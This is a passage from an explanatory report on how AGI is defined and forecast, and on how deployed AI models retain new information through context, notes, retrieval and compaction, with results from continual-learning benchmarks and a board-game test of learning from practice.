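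A question can also resolve "yes" without any new capability. The original rule for Metaculus's weaker question accepts a confident, credible statement from the developer that its system could pass, even if nobody runs the tests. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2028 could date weakly general AI to 2026. A developer could also prepare a model specifically for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rule limits how many SAT exams the system has trained on but does not mention written guides to the game, which are probably in a language model's training data.

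The Institute's question depends on the panel's opinion, which could change before or after the technology does. Panelists might vote "yes" because a product is famous, or "no" because they now hold a stricter idea of AGI than the rule's. Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misread. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so the 20% is not the probability of rapid progress. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this confusion.

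## Whether the term is useful

Forecasters could make their predicted dates for AGI easier to compare by agreeing on one definition. Some critics think forecasters will never agree on one, and others would drop the term even if they did.

### Disagreement that evidence may not settle

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People argue about where these words apply, and better information does not settle the argument, partly because calling a country a democracy also praises it. These concepts have several parts, so one person can stress elections and another equal rights. Each side knows that others use the word differently.

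*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) applies this idea to AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it covers many abilities, and researchers revise what they mean by it when a new system appears. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides accept a shared example. An adult human seems the obvious candidate, but researchers disagree about which human abilities make it a good one.

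The paper tests the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Someone who defines AGI by task performance could accept this claim if the tasks were varied enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they would reject the claim because they require all ten abilities in their AGI Score. Google DeepMind's grid placed the same systems at "Emerging", and the definition in OpenAI's Charter can't be applied without evidence about jobs. People who agreed about every test result could therefore still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

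The paper predicts that new results alone will not end the dispute, and one later case, involving the ARC-AGI benchmarks, fits that prediction. The paper cited ARC-AGI-2 as evidence against the claim because the best competition entry in 2025 had solved only 24% of the private tasks. Models have since solved most of that benchmark and nearly all of its successor, though without the competition's tight limits on computing. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI.

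The best defense of the term is that a word can be meaningful even when its boundary is disputed. Biologists have more than twenty definitions of a species, which conflict over some bacteria and hybrids but all separate cats from dogs. Similarly, no serious definition counts Deep Blue as AGI, and presumably every one would count a machine that could learn any job and do it as well as the best people in it. This defense was more convincing when every real system was clearly on one side of the boundary. The strongest models are now in the disputed area, so calling one "AGI" conveys little unless the speaker also defines the term.

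### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term harms research. They name six traps that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse, though the traps also exist elsewhere in AI.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | Journalists repeat companies' claims about AGI without asking for a definition |
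| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a visual setting |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what matters as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence leaves out which abilities society should want |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring funding and prestige |
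| Generality debt | Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for | Most papers on generality do not define it, though the word has at least eight meanings in machine learning |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a profit threshold for a technology meant to affect everyone |

Generality debt causes the clearest practical problem. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which customers will use it. If a developer sells a hospital an assistant that can supposedly do anything, nobody has specified those conditions, and the hospital has to discover them after buying it. The goal lottery has a historical precedent. For decades most researchers neglected deep learning, while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Blili-Hamelin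 and colleagues worry that concentrating on AGI could lead to a similar mistake.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" considers better definitions as a solution, and grants that "Levels of AGI" avoids the illusion of consensus by setting out the disagreements openly. But it argues that people want AGI mainly because it offers the field a single vision, and it favors many specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. It also predicts that the term will feed hype however carefully anyone defines it.

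Their case rests on examples, and they do not compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research, so it is hard to tell how much harm the term adds. If the field must have an overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, which suggests that an overall goal can be vague if the individual projects are specific. In medicine, for example, the hope of curing cancer attracts money and people, but a drug trial measures something like five-year survival among patients with one kind of tumour. AGI has sometimes guided research in the same way, for instance when Chollet built ARC-AGI because he was dissatisfied with loose talk about intelligence. The term does harm when a laboratory reports "progress towards AGI" as if that were a specific, measured result.

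### Choosing the tasks

A mathematical version of the complaint comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, who argues that AGI cannot be a property of a system alone. A complete claim would have to be of the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π is the scoring rule, and B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. Majumdar then lists nine requirements, including learning from limited practice, benefiting from earlier tasks and obeying constraints. The simplest is breadth:

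P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The system must reach the pass mark θ on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest failure rate the examiner will accept.

Suppose δ is 10%, and a system passes 98% of office tasks but only 40% of tasks in planning home repairs. If office tasks make up 90% of the mix, the system passes 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 92.2%, and meets the requirement. If they make up 80%, the same system passes 86.4% and fails. Majumdar's main claim, that whether a system meets the requirement depends on the mix of tasks, is correct. Majumdar infers that a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no definite meaning unless it specifies the tasks.

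Many practical tests, including the AGI Score and Metaculus's questions, already do this. The term "good driver" is relative in the same way, since someone who drives well in a quiet village may drive badly in central Mumbai, but people still find it useful. An examiner can also make the verdict depend less on the mix by setting a pass mark for every category. A system that passes at least 90% of the tasks in each category will pass at least 90% of any mixture of them, because the total is a weighted average. Majumdar proves a related result, that across all possible mixtures of a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest expected score equals its score on its worst task. This is a good reason to publish separate scores, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

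Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but the proof guarantees a failure only when the change is larger than δ. If the breadth requirement is 90%, a system that passes 92.2% of tasks can't fail it unless the shift in probability is at least 2.2 percentage points. For a system that passes 99%, the shift would have to be at least nine points. Majumdar makes a similar mistake in the robustness theorem by treating any chance of failure as breaking a rule that permits some failures.

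Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, an extension of Turing's result about programs that may never stop, to argue that no computer program can read the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. But the theorem does not directly apply to the systems in Majumdar's definition, because they have finite budgets. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle run a system on every task. The examiner also does not need a method that is always right about every conceivable system. If one system passes 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, the examiner can estimate its pass rate at 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The formal result therefore has little bearing on practical tests, but the simpler point about choosing the tasks applies to all of them.

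### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that generality is the wrong aim, however precisely AGI is defined. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, co-wrote the paper. It argues that people seem general only because they judge generality by the tasks they can do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to ordinary chess programs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists, and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She points out that abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

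Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a developer who spreads a fixed amount of computing over many unrelated tasks has less for each, so a specialised system should usually do better at its own task than a general one. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and doubt that the same AI should also do laundry.

Their replacement term, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), describes an AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure such an AI by how quickly it learns new skills.

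Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but "general" doesn't ordinarily mean "unlimited", since a doctor who can't perform heart surgery can still be a general practitioner. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, while law, programming and conversation share a lot of structure, and a single language model can do well at all three.

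The argument about resources is better, but it concerns how to build useful systems. SAI must still be able to learn any task humans can do, so it is about as broad as AGI and adds a superhuman standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues give no unit or procedure for measuring speed of adaptation. An examiner could choose an unfamiliar task, set a standard of performance and record how much experience a system needs to reach it. The result would depend heavily on how the examiner counted experience. Suppose a program needs two hours and 10 million simulated attempts to reach the standard, while a person needs 40 hours and 500 attempts. The program is 20 times as fast but uses 20,000 times as many attempts.

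The examiner would also have to decide whose work counts as adaptation. A DeepMind team spent years developing AlphaFold. If their work counts, the adaptation was slow, and if it doesn't, it is unclear what AlphaFold did to adapt. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so somebody must still choose the tasks, as Majumdar's argument requires. Like ARC Prize, they do not specify how long a skill must last.

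### A milestone without immediate consequences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a different objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that no threshold of ability will suddenly transform the economy or the balance of power, so an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because observers could see that it had happened and its military importance was immediate. The effects of AI depend on adoption, which may take decades, as it did with electric motors in factories.

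This argument is convincing for wages and economic growth, but weaker where the user does not need anyone's cooperation. A criminal group with an AI that finds software flaws can attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to reorganise its work, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training. But these sudden effects would come from particular abilities, so they are a reason to watch for those abilities rather than for AGI.

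Sam Altman has criticised the term since at least January 2025, when he called it "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2025) reported that he called AGI "not a super-useful term" that summer. Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told the Sources podcast that the term was "at best" very poorly defined, and that he had been going to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that the AGI era had begun. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports both remarks. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called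 it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Altman's remark is weak evidence about the term's value to anyone else. OpenAI benefits from the term because it can attract attention with it without having to pass a test. It is fair to call AGI "irrelevant" to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which have not depended on it since April 2026. That description is harder to reconcile with the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with another project that comes close to AGI.

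The Microsoft contract is also modest evidence that the term can be useful. The term let two companies agree in 2019 about a future that neither could describe. Lawyers often use vague standards, such as "reasonable care", which work because a court can decide what they mean in a particular case. A contract or safety plan can use "AGI" in the same way if it names someone independent to decide what it means. The companies later preferred dates and a payment cap, so a vague threshold may be most useful as a placeholder until the parties know enough to replace it.

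### Other terms for particular decisions

The paper on definitional alignment distinguishes several uses for a definition. Researchers who only need a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, while a forecaster needs a definition that follows a measurable trend. A safety rule should take effect early, even if this causes some false alarms. A contract needs a test that independent judges would agree on. One term is unlikely to serve all these uses well.

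"Transformative AI", a term the grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularised from 2016, means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers a collection of narrow systems as well as a single general one, so it suits a government or foundation planning for the next few decades. It is little help in deciding whether to release a model next week, because the change would come after the release.

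For that decision, a named capability threshold is much better. OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can independently find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks on well-protected systems. The company judged that Astra had reached this level and restricted its strongest cyber tools to approved security experts, without having to settle whether Astra was AGI.

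Altman has proposed moving on to "superintelligence". His candidate definition, quoted by Windows Central, is a system that would do a better job than any person as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. This would be even harder to test than the Charter's definition, since an AI and a person can't both serve the same presidential term. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) offers a substitute that is easier to measure, a system that performs well on varied tasks without humans choosing any of its settings. That might help engineers decide what to automate next, but a system could meet this definition and still be much less able than a person.

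| Decision | Most suitable term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model, and to whom | A named capability threshold | It covers only dangers that someone has listed |
| How to prepare for economic change over decades | Transformative AI | People may recognise it only afterwards |
| When AI might greatly speed up AI research | The AI Futures Project's automated coder | It covers only software engineering |
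| Which learning methods to fund | SAI | It has no agreed unit of speed or list of tasks |
| When the terms of a contract change | A date, a sum of money or a test with an independent judge | It may not match what the parties care about |
| What to call the field's broad ambition | AGI | It does not show how close anyone is |

Thresholds for individual abilities cannot entirely replace a measure of breadth. A company might test its models separately for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and find each ability just below its threshold. An agent that combined all three could still be more dangerous than a model that crossed one threshold and was poor at everything else.

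## How a released model takes in new information without changing its weights

A model with fixed weights can carry what it learns into a later conversation only as text that software saves and puts back into the context window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, expresses learning from experience as an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness keeps outside the weights, e is new experience such as a user's correction, and U is the procedure that updates the system. Since θ stays the same after release, anything the system learns has to go into s. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

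### One correction by four routes

Suppose a saleswoman at a lamp manufacturer uses an AI assistant to draft quotes. On Monday it adds value-added tax (VAT) to a quote for a Swedish hotel. She tells it to leave VAT off quotes to foreign firms that have supplied their VAT numbers.

If she asks for another quote that afternoon in the same conversation, her correction is still in the context window, and the model can use in-context learning to follow it. With the same weights, the model might give a line adding VAT a probability of 0.9 before the correction and 0.02 after it. OpenAI's researchers showed in 2020 that in-context learning extends to whole tasks. Given a few examples in its context window, such as English words followed by their French translations, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern.

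The model does not have the correction in Tuesday's conversation, and it may fail to apply it even on Monday. In a long conversation, it may overlook a single sentence from the morning or copy the VAT line from an old quote the saleswoman has since pasted in.

She could keep a single conversation open until it filled the window. If the conversation ran to 120 messages a day, averaging 100 words each, it would use roughly 16,400 tokens a day at GPT-3's ratio of 2,048 tokens to about 1,500 words. A window of a million tokens would then last 61 working days, or about twelve weeks. Adding a transcript of one hour of meetings a day, at 150 words a minute, would raise the daily total to about 28,700 tokens and fill the window after 35 working days, or seven weeks, when most people are still learning a new job.

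The second route is for the model to write notes to a file, which the harness adds to each new conversation. Tuesday's assistant then has the rule as the model wrote it down. If the note reads "No VAT for foreign customers", it omits the condition, and the assistant will leave out tax that some customers owe. Even an accurate note becomes harmful when the rule changes, unless the model finds and replaces it.

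Rewriting the notes creates a further risk, because the model must merge and generalise what it wrote earlier to keep a file short, and each revision can build on mistakes in the one before. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an experiment in which a model continually consolidated its notes. The notes helped at first, but later the system did worse than it would have with no memory. The harm depended on how much the model had written rather than on any single bad note. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies the same problem by comparing memories a model builds from all its experience at once with memories it updates batch by batch, as a working agent would.

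Notes that go into every conversation also take up space in the window, so systems with a large store rely on retrieval. Typically, the software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with each new request and inserts the closest matches into the prompt. The saleswoman's rule can stay in such a store for years, but it affects a quote only if the search finds it. On Thursday she might write, "Draft the offer for Lindqvist in Malmö", which mentions neither VAT nor foreign customers. If the software returns only ten passages, and ten earlier messages about Lindqvist's lamps match the request better than the rule does, the model won't receive the rule.

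The fourth route is compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation when the conversation outgrows the context window. Whether the summary keeps the saleswoman's condition depends on whether it seemed important at the time. Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. If each compaction independently has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the chance of it surviving ten compactions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A new conversation starts without the summary unless the harness saves it.

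Products increasingly combine these routes. OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, that lets GPT-6 Astra search earlier messages and tool outputs for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. This protects against a bad summary only if the model detects that something is missing and searches for it.

### Continual Learning Bench

All four routes can clearly preserve a fact. It is harder to tell whether they make a system better at its work, because a high score may only mean the model was already good at it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate improvement from existing ability in *Continual Learning Bench*. They built six tasks, each a sequence of problems with a shared hidden structure. The structure is specific to the task, so a model can't know it from training but can discover it from earlier problems and use it on later ones.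 Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task for realism and for whether experience ought to help.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | The frequencies of 13 channels, including those that are silent at the moment | More channels become active in each of three stages |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | A second project replaces the first after nine bugs |
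| Disease studies | 20 analyses | Which traits predict survival of a fictional disease | Each of five studies has its own variables, codes and biased sample |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Where the data is and how the database encodes it | A migration alters the database after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent's strategy changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates for each kind of product and city | Data comes from a different store each year, with new irrelevant columns |

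The database contains Amazon product reviews in tables and columns with deliberately obscure names. For example, the reviews of electronics are in a table called "g2_reviews", whose "vrf" column records whether the reviewer bought the product. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. For each question, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. A system that has retained the names might need one query to count the verified purchases of electronics and score 0.93. A system that has to find the names again might need three and score 0.80.

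Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice. In the stateful condition it kept its history, notes or stored memories from one problem to the next. In the stateless condition it started each problem afresh. The difference between the two rewards is the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided the gain by the room for improvement that the stateless system had left:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

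Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.551 on the database questions with its history and 0.205 without it. The maximum score is 1, so its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%. An agent that improved from 0.90 to 0.95 would have a higher normalised gain, 50%, because it would have closed half of its 0.10 gap to the maximum.

A system can show a high gain because it started poorly. On the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain but the lowest reward of all twelve systems. Its notes improved its very poor survival estimates, but they were still worse than a crude average. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which compares each stateful system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without any history.

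### What the twelve systems gained

"Full history" in the table below means the model received the whole record of earlier problems for as long as it fitted in the context window. With the notepad, the model kept its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one continuous conversation and compact it when it grows too long. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

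| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
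| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

The simplest method, giving the model its full history, ranked first. With it, Sonnet 4.6 closed about a quarter of the gap between its stateless score and the maximum. ACE closed less than a tenth at about twice the cost, but it used a different model. A fairer comparison for ACE is GPT-5.4 with its full history, which gained more than twice as much as ACE at less than a third of the cost.

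Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The evidence that it beats ACE is strong, but with the same model, Mem0 and the full history had nearly equal gains of 20.2% and 20.1%, both with wide margins of error. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench*, which the company helped build, gives somewhat different averages and puts Mem0 ahead, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The full history earned a higher reward than Mem0 in both sets of results.

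The gains also varied widely between tasks. Based on the results for each task, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had a normalised gain of about 71% on the furniture forecasts, 23% to 25% on the radio, software and database tasks, 7% on the disease studies and 3% on poker. Without the furniture task, its average would fall from 25.4% to about 16%. In that task, the system can save sales data and programs in a working folder, and each year's figures add directly to the data available for the next forecast. In poker, it has to infer an opponent's habits from a few noisy hands. Notes made Sonnet 4.6 much worse at poker, where it won about 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) without memory and 115 with its notepad.

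A gain of 100% is not a realistic target, which makes 25.4% harder to interpret. To reach the maximum on the database task, a system must answer every question correctly without exploratory queries, even at the start, when it knows nothing about the database. On the software task, it must fix every bug in one step. A human baseline would help, and Snorkel AI reports that it is working on one for some of the tasks.

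### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. They call each stretch of a task with the same conditions a variant. The database before the migration is one variant, for instance, and the database after it is another. On the first problem of a new variant, a system has only its earlier experience to draw on, so any gain there counts as stability. Gains on all later problems of the variant count as plasticity, because the system has had feedback under the new conditions. If B is the set of first problems and f is their share of all problems, then

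stability = f × (stateful mean on B − stateless mean on B) / (maximum − stateless mean on all problems)

Plasticity has the same form for the remaining problems, and the two add up to the normalised gain.

A system might score 0.2 on each of the 40 database questions without memory. With memory, it might score 0.2 on question 1, 0.3 on question 21, just after the migration, and 0.6 on the other 38. Its stability would be (2/40) × (0.25 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.3%, and its plasticity would be (38/40) × (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 47.5%. Stability is so low partly because only two questions count towards it, and memory could not have helped with the first. The stability figure is therefore more useful for comparing systems on the same tasks than for comparing with plasticity.

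By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with its notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new information than the full-history systems and Claude Code, which adapted best. ACE and full-history GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so most of their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions, and they lost much of it when conditions changed.

The records of individual runs show how this happens. Systems often held on to an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that answers based on it were wrong. For example, a system that has decided which column holds the price may keep using that column after the migration has added a newer one. If a model has its full history, the mistaken reasoning stays in the context window alongside the evidence against it.

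Some systems instead overreacted to the latest result. In one furniture run, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. Its overall score fell only slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated sales, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Despite several years of experience by then, it based its view of long-term demand mostly on the last round.

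In a third case the agent had the right information but didn't use it, so neither a larger window nor a better store would have fixed the problem. By the fifteenth disease study, it had read the databases of three earlier studies, which measured traits such as family history and results on memory tests. The fifteenth study did not record these traits, so the agent dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to a different study and gave all 28 the same survival estimate. Its reward was 0.005, almost exactly that of the crude average. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure of plasticity, though it is at least as much a failure to reuse old knowledge.

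Two limits of the benchmark matter for the question of AGI. Its sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an employee meets in a year. Such short sequences favour keeping the full history, a method that eventually runs out of room. Asawa and colleagues also tested no method that changes a model's weights, so the results cannot show whether such methods would do better. The models tested are no longer the newest, and in late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems.

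### When stored experience helps

Later studies agree that memory is usually better than none, but that adding further memory systems does not reliably help. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory over 346 rounds of work. All ten models did better with every kind of memory than with none. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, an added memory system did worse than the notes and skills already built into the harness. Eight of those 11 involved Hermes, a harness with strong built-in memory.

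This looks inconsistent with the survey's finding that systems with memory can do worse than systems without it. The results probably differ because they depend on how much later tasks have in common with earlier ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, as a set of controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Shu and colleagues arranged the tasks so that a system can reuse parts of earlier solutions. For example, a system might first write a program that reads dates in several formats, and later build a calendar that needs such a program. In an ordinary sequence of unrelated tasks there may be nothing to reuse, so good and bad memory designs get similar scores. According to *Always-On Agents*, such sequences also hide the damage that memory can do, which shows up only when the designers control what is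 reusable. Shu and colleagues paired the benchmark with a filter that discards unreliable experience before it enters memory.

Experience from one kind of work can also interfere with another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families of bugs. When the software retrieved a lesson only for the family of bugs that had produced it, the average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the stored lessons were the same. Across 27 further sequences with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, this arrangement beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updating. In the saleswoman's case, the assistant should retrieve the VAT rule when it drafts a quote but not when it books her a hotel. That is easy if someone has labelled the kinds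 of work in advance, but much harder for an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, provides the broadest results for newer models with fixed weights. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback.

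These results do not measure gains from retained knowledge, because *Continual Learning Exam* includes no run that resets the agent's memory before each task. The paper acknowledges that it would need one. The low pass rate at the fifth level, 23% for Opus 5, is partly a result of the rules, since an agent that fails one level automatically fails all later ones. With feedback, Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 of the 120 tasks. It then passed the second level in 68 of those 103, the third in 47 of 68, the fourth in 40 of 47 and the fifth in 28 of 40. Its pass rate on the levels it attempted shows no steady decline that would suggest it was losing track of earlier work.

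### Replaying a board game with notes

The clearest recent evidence of improvement comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which an agent repeatedly plays the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. The game uses cards and requires little spatial reasoning, and an experienced person needs two to four hours to play the section once. The agent has the rulebook, a card lookup, a map and a folder for notes. It plays ten times, knowing that only the last two games count. Its score is the better of those two results, out of 21 objectives.

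To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score in a run of only two games, where it has to do its best immediately. The difference is the benefit of eight practice games. Unlike the stateless condition in Continual Learning Bench, the shorter run still allows notes and compaction, because the text of even one game is too long for the model to handle without them.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over as many as 30 games, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models played better first games than older ones but did not improve more with practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher in one setting when given ten games instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes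 the change since July to better notes. Models can therefore now learn something from practice in an unfamiliar game without changing their weights, though the result comes from one game and five runs per model.

A high score is weaker evidence of learning than an improvement in score. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of the planning that the test was supposed to measure. The perfect scores alone do not show whether Astra discovered the card's value through practice or worked it out from the card's text.

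Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. Since Astra's release, the average scores of leading models have exceeded the median person's score, and some runs have equalled the best person's. Whether people learn faster than the models is less clear. A person can play for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each player's last two games with the first two. The players knew that the first games did not count, which may have lowered those scores and exaggerated their improvement.

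The test also gives some idea of how much history a model can use. Epoch AI ran five models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and again at a higher limit, between about 880,000 and 950,000 tokens for most models. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored about four points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same with both. Only Claude Fable 5 did better with the higher limit, by 11.9 points. A million-token window may hold seven weeks of the saleswoman's messages and meetings, but a model may draft better quotes from the last nine days and a good summary of the rest.

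An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. The learning scores may therefore understate what the same models could do with more help.

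Better notes would not have solved the whole problem in July. The game's main tactical difficulty is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and random play lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The two models' days lasted about half as many rounds as the expert's. When Epoch AI gave models all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take helped more. The models were evidently better at following explicit steps than at using general advice to make good decisions during play.

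## Changing the weights after release: forgetting and the methods against it

Notes, retrieval and summaries do not change a model's weights, which store nearly all of its abilities. A developer could instead keep training a released model on each day's work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the network already had. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after teaching a small network to add one to other digits and then to add two. As the network learned the second set of sums, it lost nearly all of the first.

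### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Task A is to double a number, and task B is to triple it. For an input of 1, the squared errors are (w − 2)² and (w − 3)². Training on A brings w to 2. Training on B then brings w to 3, which raises the error on A from 0 to 1. No value of w is right for both tasks, so one weight is too few to learn both.

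Forgetting also happens when there is enough room. Suppose a model has two weights and two inputs, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 1. In task B both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 0. The losses are

loss on A = (w₁ − 1)²

loss on B = (w₁ + w₂)²

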